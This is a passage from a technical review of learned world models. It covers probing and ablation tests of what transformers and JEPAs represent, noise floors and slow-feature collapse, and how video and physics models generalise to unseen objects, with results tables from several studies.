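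A model's internal state may be incoherent even when a probe can read it. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, which preceded their inductive bias probe, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan. A network trained on shortest routes nearly always proposed a legal next turn, and a linear probe could read the current intersection in 91% of cases. Two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination should allow the same continuations, but the network scored 0.10 out of 1 on a test of this requirement.

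Replacing 1% of the network's turns with other legal ones lowered the share of valid routes from 99% to 69%. A network trained on random walks scored 0.50 on the same test, and 97% of its routes remained valid even with half of its turns replaced. This fits the theoretical result that a model needs varied actions to learn their effects, because shortest routes nearly always take the same turn at a given place towards a given destination. The random-walk network also had more data and parameters than the first network. But another network of its size, trained on 31 million slightly altered shortest routes, scored only 0.05, so size alone does not explain the improvement.

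### Changing what the commands mean

A probe with enough capacity may compute a state itself from traces of the input, and comparison with an untrained network only partly checks for this. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, proposed a different baseline. They studied a transformer trained on short programs that steer a robot around a grid. The training text contained the first grid, the last grid and the commands, but not the grids in between. They tested how well a probe could read the robot's intermediate states.

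The baseline was a probe for an imaginary world in which the commands have other meanings. "Turn right" turns the robot left, "turn left" moves it forward, and "move" turns it right. The imaginary states are as hard to compute from the commands as the true ones, but they are not the states behind the network's training data. If the true states can be probed more accurately than the imaginary ones, the difference must come from the network.

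The correction reversed one comparison. For states after six to ten commands, which had appeared in training as final grids, a nonlinear probe was right about 51% of the time and beat the baseline by 15 points. For earlier and later states, it was right about 58% of the time but beat the baseline by only 7 points.

The choice of baseline also matters, because a control too close to the original can hide knowledge that a network has. When Jin and Rinard swapped only left and right, the difference disappeared. They attribute this to the similarity of the two sets of states, since the swap usually just mirrors the robot's path.

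### Shuffled sequences in seven domains

Shuffling the training data is another way to test what simple statistics can achieve. Unlike a fixed permutation of pixels, it destroys the rule behind the data. In a small study posted online in 2026, a researcher trained transformers on three versions of the data from each of seven domains: Othello, Bach's music, city streets, aircraft tracks, sequences of permutations, mazes and web server logs. The first version was the real data. The second shuffled the symbols within each sequence, which preserves which symbols occur together. The third shuffled the symbols across all sequences, which preserves only how common each symbol is.

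In three domains, the share of valid predictions shows how much depended on order:

| Domain | Valid next symbol | Real data | Shuffled within sequences | Shuffled across all sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach's music | a note within seven semitones | 96% | 64% | 56% |
| London streets | a place that the map connects to the last one | 99.7% | 0.06% | 0.006% |
| Aircraft tracks | a physically plausible change | 94.0% | 39.8% | 16.5% |

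For the streets, nearly all the accuracy came from the real order. For the music, more than half of the predictions were valid even when no order remained to learn, probably because the notes come from a limited range. The baseline for the 96% on real music is therefore 56% or 64%.

The researcher also performed activation transplants, which replace the network's hidden state at one point in a sequence with the state from another sequence. If the network then continues as the sequence that supplied the state would, its predictions depend on what that state encodes. For the phase of an aircraft's flight (climbing, cruising or descending), the effect was 0.47 after training on real tracks, 0.31 after shuffling within tracks and zero after shuffling across them. About two thirds of the effect remained when the readings within each track were out of order, so much of it may reflect which readings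 tend to occur in the same flight.

Transplants gave weaker evidence than probes that the city networks had learned a map. Probes could read which part of the city a route had reached, and this ability almost vanished after shuffling across all sequences. In the transplants, however, about 0.74 of the total effect of 0.94 was already present in the embedding table, which holds the initial code the network assigns to each symbol before attention. Places that occur on the same routes can acquire similar codes without the network computing a position from the route. In the music, by contrast, information about how one note leads to the next appeared only after the first layer had combined the notes.

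The study's main hypothesis was that a network encodes a feature if, and only if, it needs that feature to predict the next symbol. The researcher published two tests of it before running them, and both results went against it. Predicting the next step through a maze requires the current cell and the goal but not the starting cell. Yet a probe identified the starting cell with 20% accuracy in the trained network and 5% in an untrained one, a difference above the preset limit of 10 points. In the server logs, a probe could also recover the number of large responses so far. The difference from an untrained network was 0.22 after correcting for position in the sequence, above the limit of 0.10.

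The starting cell is one of the input symbols, so attention may copy it forward. Copying does not explain the count, which the network has to accumulate. These results differ from those in PokeWorld, where networks lost information about stiffness unless the loss rewarded keeping it. A predictive objective evidently does not guarantee that a network discards all the information it does not need for prediction.

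All of these experiments were small, with networks of 0.27 to 13 million parameters. For mazes and server logs, the researcher also measured only how well the network predicted the text, without directly checking that the predicted steps were valid. The failed predictions still serve as counterexamples, but the effect sizes may not carry over to larger models.

### Sudoku neurons

Sudoku allows a more selective ablation, because one board can provide both the target and the control. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on the steps of a Sudoku-solving program, and it solved 97.5% of new puzzles. Linear probes on its middle layers could detect perfectly whether a digit was already present in a given row, column or box, while probes for the digit in a single cell reached only about 80%. The network's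 internal state therefore tracked the rows, columns and boxes that the rules act on more closely than it tracked individual cells.

Kniazev and Fijalkow found 91 neurons in the last layer that respond when only one digit remains possible for a particular cell. They chose 1,000 boards on which two cells each had only one possible digit and replaced the activity of one cell's neurons with its average. The probability of the correct move in that cell fell by 0.59, while the score for the other cell's move, measured before conversion to a probability, rose slightly. General damage to the network would probably have affected both cells.

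When one of these neurons fires, it raises the scores of all nine digits for its cell by nearly the same amount, so it does not determine which digit goes there. By then, earlier layers have already ranked the correct digit first in 98.8% of cases. The ablation therefore removes the signal to fill that cell now but leaves the information about which digit belongs there largely intact.

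## What models do with noise

The training experiments so far used worlds with a rule to find. Pure noise has no rule, but researchers can also add noise to a world that has one, for example by laying static over a video of a moving object. A good model should fail on pure noise but still find the rule beneath added noise.

### The lowest possible error

Suppose every value in a recording has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of all the others. A constant prediction c has an average squared error of 1 + c², so the best constant is the mean, with an error of 1. Earlier values carry no information about later ones, so no model of any size can do better on average. Persistence, which predicts that each value will equal the previous one, has an error of 2 because the variance of the difference between two independent values is the sum of their variances.

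Real noise often drifts. Let ρ be the correlation between successive values, and let a model predict k times the current value:

average of (x(t+1) − k·x(t))² = 1 − 2kρ + k²

Persistence has k = 1, so its error is 2(1 − ρ). The error is lowest at k = ρ, where it is 1 − ρ². If the noise is Gaussian and each value depends only on the one before, no predictor can have a lower error than this.

| Correlation between steps | Predicting the mean | Persistence | Best possible |
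|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.0199 |

When successive values have a correlation of 0.9, the best model explains 81% of the variance and persistence explains 80%, so slow drift alone can make a model look competent, as with the drifting patterns described earlier. A fair test compares the model with both persistence and the mean. On independent noise, predicting the mean halves the error of persistence, so a model that beats persistence by that much may have learned only the average.

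Predicting further ahead makes drift easier to detect. A drifting value's correlation with its starting value is 0.9ⁿ after n steps. By seven steps, predicting no change gives an error of 1.04, which is worse than the error of 1 from always predicting the mean. At 22 steps, even the best predictor has an error of 0.99. A ball bouncing between walls stays predictable for much longer. However, a chaotic system can also become unpredictable, even though it follows an exact rule.

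### Errors below the floor

On independent noise, an error of 1 is the correct result, and a clearly lower error on test data suggests that information about the answer has leaked to the model. Over 10,000 Gaussian values, the average squared error typically varies by about 0.014 by chance, so 0.98 is unremarkable but 0.90 suggests a leak. Preprocessing can cause one. For example, if it subtracts each pixel's average over a ten-frame clip, the pixel's ten values add up to zero, so the first nine determine the tenth.

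Training error can fall below the floor without leakage, because a model can memorise noise. A linear predictor with 100 coefficients, fitted to 1,000 examples of pure noise, has an expected error of 0.90 on those examples and about 1.11 on new ones.

A low loss means even less for a latent predictor, because representation collapse brings the prediction loss to zero. Dividing the loss by the variance of the codes restores the floor of 1 if each code comes from a single frame. If the encoder reads two frames at a time, successive codes may share a frame. If each code copied one pixel from each of its two frames, half of it would then be predictable from the previous code, even on white noise.

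Kim, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure*, trained an image classifier on 1.2 million images of white noise, randomly assigned to 1,001 classes. They showed it the three corners of a triangle without the sides, and measured whether its internal state resembled its state for a complete triangle. They found no such resemblance, however long the corner pieces were. A network trained on photographs did show the resemblance, more strongly as the corner pieces grew longer.

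An untrained network had a weak version of the effect, presumably because of its architecture. Training on noise therefore removed this initial bias, so a noise-trained network and an untrained one are different controls. Like the results on the four datasets described earlier, the white-noise result cannot show which property of photographs the effect depends on.

### Filtering out a drifting distractor

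Latent prediction can help remove noise from observations of a world that follows a rule. *VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) tests this on a linear system where each observation has 20 numbers. Each observation mixes a four-number signal, which rotates by a fixed rule with slight random changes, with a four-number distractor, which keeps 0.9 of its value at each step. By the formula above, 19% of the distractor's variance is unpredictable from one step to the next. The latent state has only four numbers, so it cannot hold both the signal and the distractor.

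At the strongest noise setting, a linear probe recovered the signal from a JEPA with an R² of 0.93, the same as with no distractor. The R² was 0.50 for a model that reconstructed the current observation and 0.58 for one that predicted the full next observation. Both models had to account for the distractor because it made up much of the observation. The JEPA's loss rewarded predictability, not size, and the signal was more predictable than the distractor.

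Huang reports one training run for each setting and mentions that the ordinary JEPA occasionally collapsed in other runs. Huang also describes a distractor with up to 64 times the signal's variance, but the published signal-to-noise ratio of −2.2 decibels implies that the noise was weaker, at about 1.7 times.

### Noise that never changes

The same bias toward predictable features is harmful when the noise is more predictable than the object. A background that stays fixed throughout an episode is perfectly predictable, so an encoder can represent the background and discard everything that moves, a failure called slow-feature collapse.

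Sobal and colleagues first reported the problem with JEPAs in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022). In their 17-frame videos, known actions moved a dot around a square covered in noise. The noise changed either in every frame or only between videos. They trained JEPAs on a million videos, with two kinds of protection against collapse, then used a linear probe to read the dot's position from the predicted latent states.

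With changing noise, the JEPAs did at least as well as a model trained to reconstruct the images. They failed with fixed noise, even after separate tuning for every noise level. Reconstruction still worked when the noise was 1.5 times as bright as the dot, perhaps because the latent state had 512 numbers instead of the four in Huang's system.

An encoder can fail by copying a few background pixels. Every frame of a video then gets the same code, so the predictor only has to repeat it, and the error is zero (ρ = 1 in the formula for persistence). The codes still differ between videos, which satisfies the variance and covariance penalties. The total loss is therefore as low as possible, even though the latent state contains nothing about the dot.

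A second dataset replaced the noise with two extra dots, one stationary and one moving at random. The table gives the typical error of the probe in a square with sides of length 1:

| Training | Dot moved by known actions | Dot moving at random | Stationary dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA, variance and covariance penalties | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| JEPA, contrastive loss | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
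| Reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| None (random weights) | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |

Both JEPAs located the stationary dot well and the controlled one badly. The model trained with variance and covariance penalties did worse on the controlled dot than an untrained network.

### Noise that changes slowly

Most real nuisances, such as drifting light, fall between these extremes. In *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, Gulati and Nemenman (2026) varied how long the noise lasted in videos of the moving dot. They used contrastive losses, which reward a model when its prediction is closer to the true next code than to other codes, called negatives. When the negatives came from other videos, as they usually do, the probe's error rose steadily as the noise lasted longer, until it was close to that of guessing, and using longer videos did not help.

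When the negatives came from the same video instead, every candidate had the same background, so encoding the background no longer helped to find the right one. On fixed noise, the error fell to about that of a network trained directly on the dot's position. The same change worked on film of a real pendulum with added noise. The error still peaked when the noise lasted about as long as the video. This peak shrank with longer videos but never disappeared.

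This remedy needs videos in which the system visits many different states. If a pendulum completes more than one swing, some of the negatives show the same state as the right answer, but the loss still pushes their codes apart. The remedy also gives the encoder no reason to keep anything else that stays constant through an episode, which would include the hidden mass and drag in PokeWorld. Gulati and Nemenman did not test losses without negatives, such as the one in LeWorldModel.

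### Why stronger penalties on the codes do not help

Sobal and colleagues showed that a collapsed solution exists for Gaussian noise and one type of penalty. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) proved a more general result in *H-JEPA* that covers every penalty that depends only on the overall distribution of codes, including the Gaussian penalty in LeWorldModel.

If the background varies continuously from episode to episode but stays fixed within each one, some function of it gives a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. A second function can turn that number into codes with any desired distribution, so an encoder that combines the two can satisfy the penalty exactly. Because its codes never change within an episode, its prediction error is also zero. This construction fails if all episodes share one background, which explains why LeWorldModel works on simulated tasks with a fixed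 camera and scene.

A second theorem shows that the prediction error can't be lower than the randomness in whatever the encoder represents. A fixed background has no randomness, so collapse is always among the best solutions. But an arm whose motion follows exactly from the actions has none either, so the theorem doesn't determine which of the two the encoder will learn to represent. On DROID, a collection of real robot videos in which the scene changes between episodes, it learned the background. In all fifteen runs with only the Gaussian penalty, replacing the actions with those of another episode eventually changed the predictions by less than 5%.

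One countermeasure is to reward codes for changing over time. The encoder then gains by representing a feature instead of the background if the feature's lowest possible error, divided by its persistence error, is below the weight on this reward. This ratio is 0 for an arm that follows its commands exactly. For noise with correlation ρ, it is (1 + ρ)/2, which gives 0.5 for independent noise and 0.95 when ρ is 0.9. A weight between the two ratios would select the arm over the noise.

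However, the features in a working DROID model had a measured ratio of 0.51, so hardly any weight could favour them over flickering noise. With the three weights that Zhang and colleagues tried, the predictions still depended on the actions, but none of the models' plans worked reliably better than keeping the arm still.

### Inferring the action

Inverse dynamics, used in *Sensorimotor World Models*, also counters slow-feature collapse. It trains a second network to infer the action from the codes. If the codes contain only the background and the actions are unrelated to the scene, this network can do no better than predict the average action. With actions scaled to a variance of 1, its error is then at least 1, the same minimum as on pure noise, so the training loss penalizes collapse.

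On DROID, Zhang and colleagues measured how closely a planned path of the robot's hand followed an expert's, where 0% means staying still and 100% means the same path. With inverse dynamics, the score was about 31%. Without it, no setting averaged more than 8.4% at its best point in training, and scores later fell below zero. They did not run the plans on a robot. Models with inverse dynamics but no Gaussian penalty collapsed at every weight tested, so inverse dynamics was not enough by itself.

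The method needs recorded actions and rewards only information that helps to infer them. In the three-dot experiment, it located the controlled dot but lost the stationary one, which could have been the goal of a task. It also does not remove distractors that the encoder already represents.

### Predicting the difference between frames

Subtracting one frame from the next cancels a fixed background without using actions. *MotionJEPA* (Karmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a second encoder that turns this difference image into a separate code. A small network must predict that code from the latent states of the two frames, so the latent states have to include whatever changed. A Gaussian penalty on the latent states also helps to keep static features.

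They compared models on a synthetic version of Pong in which the actions control both bats. A nonlinear probe tried to recover each feature, with 0 meaning perfect recovery and 1 no better than guessing the average:

| Model | Ball | Bats | Score display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.115 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.003 |
| Inverse dynamics | 1.001 | 0.002 | 1.002 |
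| MotionJEPA | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

LeWorldModel kept only the slowly changing score, and inverse dynamics kept only the bats, although all three features could be recovered fairly well from an untrained network. Tuning brought LeWorldModel's average error on Pong down to 0.061, but on a golf game with moving obstacles it stayed at 0.76. In a third game, the probe's error for the player's character fell to about 0.1 and then climbed back to 1, but the training loss did not reflect this.

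Karmann and colleagues also tested planning on four control tasks, each with a wood-grain background that changed only between episodes. Over 25 steps, LeWorldModel succeeded in 20.4% of trials on average, inverse dynamics in 77.2%, MotionJEPA in 81.8%, and the last two combined in 86.4%. Removing the Gaussian penalty on MotionJEPA's latent states lowered its success rate to 65.4%, so the static features mattered too.

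The method suits these backgrounds because they never moved, so they cancel when one frame is subtracted from another. Noise that changes in every frame does not cancel. The difference between two independent noise images, each with a variance of 1, has a variance of 2, for the same reason that persistence has an error of 2. A moving distractor also appears in the difference image, alongside the object that matters.

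### Separating what the actions control

*CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) splits a latent state of 192 numbers into 128 for what the actions control and 64 for everything else, including distractors. Only the predictor for the controllable part receives the action. An inverse-dynamics loss makes that part informative about actions, and an opposite loss penalises the other part if the action can be inferred from it. The planner measures distance to the goal using only the controllable part.

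The distractors were coloured rectangles that slid along the edge of the image at constant speed without covering the task. Success rates in per cent were:

| Task | LeWorldModel, no distractors | LeWorldModel, two distractors | Inverse dynamics, two distractors | CF-JEPA, no distractors | CF-JEPA, two distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (two-joint arm) | 86 | 7 | 10 | 61 | 48 |
| PushT (pushing a block) | 96 | 1 | 86 | 78 | 87 |
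| Cube (moving a cube) | 74 | 42 | 84 | 81 | 85 |
| TwoRoom (navigation) | 87 | 33 | 98 | 95 | 95 |

LeWorldModel's results show that moving distractors can also cause collapse. But the distractors are rectangles with a fixed colour and width, so the test can't show how much their predictable motion contributed to the collapse.

With two distractors, separating the latent state improved on plain inverse dynamics only in Reacher. Its advantage grew with more distractors. With 64 rectangles, CF-JEPA succeeded in 57% of PushT trials and inverse dynamics in 27%. The Cube results are weak evidence about vision, because the planner could succeed there even with the camera pointing away from the robot. A separate reaching task required the model to see the arm. With 16 distractors in that task, CF-JEPA came within two centimetres of the target in 35% of trials, compared with 22% for inverse dynamics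 and 21% for LeWorldModel.

The separation hurts performance when there are no distractors, where CF-JEPA trailed LeWorldModel by 25 points on Reacher and 18 on PushT. On PushT, CF-JEPA did better with distractors than without. Byrd and colleagues suggest that the Gaussian penalty forces both parts of the latent state to hold information, so in a clean scene some useful information ends up in the part the planner ignores. Probes supported this, since the block's position and angle were easier to read from the controllable part after training with distractors.

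### Distractors that move predictably

A ceiling fan or a clock hand moves without randomness. The H-JEPA theorems do not distinguish such an object from a fixed background, because encoding either one adds no prediction error. Difference images include the moving object, and inverse dynamics does not penalise encoding it.

Predicting over longer intervals helps a model ignore a distractor only if the distractor's motion eventually becomes unpredictable. H-JEPA stacks JEPAs, each predicting further ahead than the one below. In one test, a distractor moved smoothly but occasionally jumped to a random place. Its position became harder to recover at the higher levels, where a jump was more likely to fall within the interval, while the position of the controlled agent remained easy to recover. The rotation of a fan that never changes speed would not become harder to recover in this way, because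 it stays predictable.

CF-JEPA can put noise such as a moving fan in the part of the latent state that the planner ignores. This is safe only if nothing in that part affects the robot's task, which isn't true when a person works beside the robot. Sobal and colleagues note that a model trained on dashboard video might encode the slow, predictable clouds and miss the traffic. The driver controls neither the clouds nor the other cars, so separating out what the driver's actions control could discard both.

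## What happens with unseen objects

A model can fail on an unfamiliar object for three reasons:

1. The encoder does not represent the object, so its position or outline is missing from the latent state.
2. The dynamics do not transfer. The latent state describes the object well, but the predictor applies a rule that holds only for familiar objects.
3. The property that governs the motion, such as mass, cannot be seen.

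Even a model that has learned the true rule can predict wrongly when a property the rule depends on is hidden. Suppose a robot pushes sealed boxes that look identical. Half weigh 1 kg and half weigh 4 kg, and each push has an impulse of 2 newton-seconds. Speed is impulse divided by mass, so without friction a light box moves off at 2 m/s and a heavy one at 0.5 m/s. If a model has learned this law perfectly but has no information about a new box's mass, its best prediction under a squared-error loss is the average, 1.25 m/s, which is wrong by 0.75 m/s every time. A model that has only memorised the average speed of pushed boxes makes the same error.

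The two models' predictions differ once they have seen the box move. If it moved off at 0.5 m/s, the causal learner can infer that the box's mass is 4 kg and predict that a push of 6 newton-seconds from rest would give it a speed of 1.5 m/s. The other model still predicts 1.25 m/s. Failure on a new object is therefore evidence against a causal rule only if the model had the information needed to predict the object's motion.

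### Handling the object first

*PhysiCalWorld* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a model information about an object's physical properties by having the robot handle the object briefly first. A second encoder compresses the recording into a single vector, which the predictor then uses. Training doesn't require labels for mass or friction. It only requires recordings grouped by physical settings, so that the model can learn to use one recording to predict another from the same group.

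They added this method to DINO-WM, a world model that predicts the features computed by a pretrained image network. The table shows its success rate on 75 planning tasks per environment, all with physical settings absent from training:

| Environment | Hidden property | DINO-WM | With a recording | With the true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (pushing a block) | centre of mass | 53.3% | 62.7% | 60.0% |
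| Reacher (two-joint arm) | joint damping | 52.0% | 61.3% | 86.7% |
| BeerPong (bouncing a ball into a cup) | energy lost in a bounce | 44.0% | 80.0% | 86.7% |
| FetchSlide (striking a puck) | mass, friction and air drag | 26.7% | 56.0% | 66.7% |

In BeerPong, the hidden property caused most of the failures, and the recording made up for most of the missing information. In Push-T, even providing the true centre of mass added only five successes out of 75, so most failures there had another cause. A longer history window did not replace the recording, since it raised success in BeerPong only to 50.7% and lowered it slightly in FetchSlide.

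### Imitating the nearest training case

The best-known evidence that dynamics can fail to transfer comes from Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*. They trained video diffusion models on simulated objects, then tested them on new videos with speeds and sizes from the training range (in-distribution), speeds and sizes beyond that range (out-of-distribution), and new combinations of familiar objects (combinatorial).

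For a ball moving at constant speed, a model with 310 million parameters had a velocity error of 0.012 within the training range, close to the 0.010 error that came from measuring speed in the video. Outside that range its error was 0.427, and a larger model did no better. More data did not reliably help. A medium-sized model had an out-of-range error of 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

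Hidden information can't explain this failure, because the model saw three frames, which are enough to determine the ball's velocity. The encoder is also an unlikely cause, since Kang and colleagues checked that it and its decoder could reproduce such videos accurately, so the most likely cause is the dynamics.

To see what the models had learned instead of the law, Kang and colleagues trained one on balls moving right at speeds between 2.5 and 4. When they showed it slower balls, it tended to speed them up. After they added mirrored videos to the training data, some slow balls that started out moving right suddenly reversed. Kang and colleagues conclude that the models imitate the closest training example. It is unclear what counts as closest, since a speed of 1 to the right is numerically closer to 2.5 to the right than to 2.5 to the left.

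The models did not always copy training examples. A model trained on only very slow and very fast balls pushed intermediate speeds towards one extreme or the other, but models handled these speeds correctly when the gap in the training data was smaller. In collisions, errors were small for unseen pairs of speeds surrounded by training examples and large for pairs outside the region covered by the data. A model could produce this pattern without learning a law of motion, because a smooth curve fitted through the training examples would also be accurate between them and unreliable beyond them.

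Kang and colleagues also tested which features determine the match. They trained one model only on red balls and blue squares. Given a red square, the model turned it into a ball as soon as the given frames ended, and it turned blue balls into squares. This happened in all 1,400 test cases, so colour outweighed shape. A model trained on small red balls and large blue ones kept the colour and changed the size in all 202 cases. Comparing the other pairs ranked the features, from strongest to weakest, as colour, size, velocity and shape.

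This order may depend on the values chosen. The sizes differed by a factor of two and the speeds by a factor of four, and two similar shades might have mattered less than red and blue. The training data were also ambiguous, because "red things are balls" and "things keep their shape" fitted every video equally well. The models needed an inductive bias to favour the second rule, and they evidently lacked one.

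### Building motion into the model

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning How the World Evolves*, supplied such a bias and did much better on the same simulator. Their model reduces each frame to the centres and widths of a set of image features. From three frames it computes velocity and acceleration by subtraction, and then predicts each later step by addition:

new acceleration = old acceleration + f
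new velocity = old velocity + new acceleration
new position = old position + new velocity

Only the correction f comes from a trained network. Outside the training range, the model's position error rose by an average of 0.013 across five kinds of motion, compared with 0.300 for a diffusion model of the kind Kang and colleagues used. This advantage shrank from 24-fold to 5-fold when one model learned all five kinds of motion at a lower resolution.

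Both parts of the design mattered. The rise in error was 0.168 when the network predicted the change in the latent state directly, without the built-in addition, and 0.090 when it kept the addition but used ordinary image features.

However, acceleration is constant in three of the five kinds of motion (constant speed, free fall, and a ball that steadily grows or shrinks). The model is correct in these cases if f is zero, so the designers had in effect supplied the rule. Collisions and bounces are a better test because the network has to learn f. Its error rose by 0.027 for collisions and 0.018 for bounces, compared with 0.134 and 0.179 for the diffusion model, so its advantage was smaller but still clear.

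The model also worked on objects with new appearances. After training only on red balls moving right, it correctly predicted the motion of a blue square moving left, and it succeeded in a similar test with a ball textured like the Earth. Li and colleagues show these cases as images and report no error values. The results are less surprising given the model's design, because the latent state describes position and extent, and the decoder produces each new frame by warping the last real one. The objects also moved by the same laws as those in training, so only their appearance and direction were new.

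These results show that a network trained only on video can extrapolate simple motion if its design already contains part of the mechanics. They don't contradict Kang and colleagues' finding about scale, because the improvement came from the architecture and the new model was 26 times smaller than the diffusion model.

### A house made of a triangle and a square

A new shape is a harder test than a new colour, because shape also affects how an object bounces and turns. *Semigroup-JEPA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests both new shapes and new strengths of gravity. Its model extends LeWorldModel, takes the strength of gravity as an input, and trains on five-step rollouts instead of single steps. The simulated videos show a flat shape that gets one push, then falls and bounces inside a box.

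Gravity was usually between 3 and 5 in training, and test values ranged from −2, where objects fall upwards, to 10. For squares, the average position error after 44 steps was 1.03 metres, about half that of LeWorldModel (2.07) and DINO-WM (2.01). Supplying a false value for gravity increased the error, so the predictor used this input.

Knowing the form of the law does not make extrapolation safe. In a simplified linear version of the problem, Liu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the systematic one-step error that grows in proportion to:

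√(1 + (g − 4)²/0.5²)

Here g is the gravity in the test, 4 is the training average and 0.5 is the standard deviation. The limit at g = 10 is about 12 times the limit at g = 4. A small error in the estimated effect of gravity barely matters near the training average but matters more farther from it.

In the test on a new shape, a model trained on triangles and squares was shown a "house", a right triangle joined to a square. A probe trained on houses decoded the object's state from the frozen model. This model was compared with one trained on houses from the start.

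To locate the errors, Liu and colleagues used a true-latent control, in which the probe reads the encodings of real house frames and the predictor plays no part. The table divides the errors of the model trained on triangles and squares by those of the house-trained model, so 1 means equally good:

| Quantity | Real frames, encoder only | After a 44-step rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.90 | 1.40 |
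| Velocity | 1.23 | 1.70 |
| Total rotation | 1.12 | 3.36 |

The encoder did nearly as well on houses as one trained on them, and slightly better for position. Most of the gap appeared in prediction. Position transferred best and rotation worst, with a rotation error of 0.79 turns compared with 0.23 for the house-trained model. Small errors in spin add up over a rollout, and a house hits the walls in ways that triangles and squares don't. Adding pentagons to the training data did not consistently improve the results.

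The control does not fully rule out the encoder as the cause of the failure. The probe was trained on houses, so it could adapt to the encoder's codes for them, but the predictor could not. If the encoder arranged the information differently for houses than for squares, the probe would still read it correctly while the predictor failed. A probe trained only on triangles and squares, then tested on houses, would help rule this out.

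For squares, Liu and colleagues also separated the two components by freezing trained encoders and fitting new predictors to them. An encoder that had trained alongside a recurrent network gave about 12% less rollout error than one that had trained alongside a transformer, whichever type of new predictor they used. (The paper's introduction attributes the gain to the predictor, but this experiment points to the encoder.)

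### Swapping bowls

*ORD-WM* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot model that encodes each object's shape from a cloud of 3D points and predicts only how the object shifts and rotates, so its predictions cannot turn a square into a ball. In a simulated sequence of a gripper handling a bowl, the researchers replaced the bowl with unfamiliar ones of other shapes and kept the gripper's actions the same. The model predicted that the gripper would lift two of the new bowls but not a third.

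The different outcomes look plausible given the shapes of the bowls, and they suggest that the model's predictions depend on geometry. But Weng and colleagues report no comparison with a simulator, so this evidence is only qualitative. The new bowls came from RoboCasa, and the encoder's training data included objects from that collection, so the bowls may have been new only to the dynamics model. The encoder's error in reconstructing surfaces was about 1.6 times as high on a separate collection of unseen objects as on familiar ones.

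The model also cannot distinguish between objects that look the same but differ in mass or friction, as Weng and colleagues acknowledge. It would make the same prediction for a plastic bowl and a lead one of the same shape.

### Familiar objects in new combinations

A scene can be new even if every object in it is familiar. In Kang and colleagues' combinatorial test, each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other types of object, which gives 70 combinations. They held out ten of these and asked people to judge whether the generated videos looked physically wrong:

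| Combinations in training | Wrong, familiar combinations | Wrong, new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

The number of videos grew with the number of combinations. But the first model did well on familiar combinations, so too little variety is a more likely cause of its failures than too few videos. The six combinations included every pair of the eight types, so seeing each pair together was not enough.

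*Relational Structural Causal Models* (Ejaz and Bareinboim, 2026) explains why such data can be insufficient in principle. In one example, drivers decide whether to brake using a rule based on traffic signals and pedestrians, but 20% of the time they do the opposite. If every car in the data faces at most one signal, the rules "brake if at least one signal tells pedestrians to walk" and "brake if an odd number do" give identical predictions for that data. At a new junction where two signals show "walk" and nobody is crossing, the first rule gives a braking probability of 0.8 and the second gives 0.2.

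The first theorem generalises this example. For any set of observed scenes, there are two models that agree on all of them but disagree about a scene with a new arrangement of objects. This applies even to prediction without intervention. The second theorem shows that, even for a single arrangement, complete knowledge of what usually happens does not determine the effect of every intervention, as in the example of the two lamps and the hidden coin.

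Further assumptions make inference possible. If we know which objects influence which, and no hidden cause interferes, then what we learn about a car facing one signal and two pedestrians applies to any other car in the same situation. It doesn't extend to a car facing two signals unless we also assume that the only thing that matters about the signals is whether at least one shows "walk".

Ejaz and Bareinboim tested this with neural networks that received the graph of influences but not that last assumption. The networks had to estimate how likely a car was to brake if somebody made the pedestrians in its path cross. They succeeded for cars with no more neighbouring signals and pedestrians than in training. After training on cars with at most one signal, they failed for a car with two. Adding data from a second scene restored their accuracy.

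In mechanics, the corresponding assumption is that forces add. Without it, seeing every pair of objects collide isn't enough to determine what happens when three collide at once. Some of the failures in Kang and colleagues' test may therefore have occurred because the training data didn't determine the right answer, not because the learning method was poor. *ACWM-Phys* (2026), a benchmark for video models that take actions as input, raises the same question about changes in the number of objects by testing models on scenes with four or more cubes, which don't appear in training.

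### Changing appearance and dynamics separately

To isolate the cause of a failure, an ablation should change an object's appearance and its dynamics separately. Suppose a model has learned to predict how discs slide when pushed. One test gives a disc a new texture but keeps its outline, mass and friction. Another keeps the familiar look and changes the mass, as Tan and colleagues did in PokeWorld. The model makes this second prediction twice, before and after it has seen the disc respond to a push. Idealised models would give these results:

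| Model | New texture, old mass | Old texture, new mass, no push seen | Old texture, new mass, one push seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rule, but an encoder tied to familiar textures | wrong | wrong | right |
| General encoder, but dynamics tied to familiar masses | right | wrong | wrong |
| General encoder and true rule | right | wrong | right |

All three models fail when an object's mass is new and they haven't seen it pushed, so that result alone can't distinguish them. The house and the bowls don't separate the causes either, because a new outline changes both the image and how the object makes contact. The Earth-textured ball is close to the first test, and *PhysiCalWorld* is close to the other two. No study described here runs all three tests on the same model.

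Texture and mass must also be unrelated in the training data. If every red disc had been heavy, even a model that had learned the true rule would get a light red disc wrong, because it would reasonably infer the wrong mass from the colour. A model that predicts correctly for a new texture, and for a new mass after seeing one push, may still fail with a familiar disc in a new combination of state and action.

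## Tests of pretrained video models

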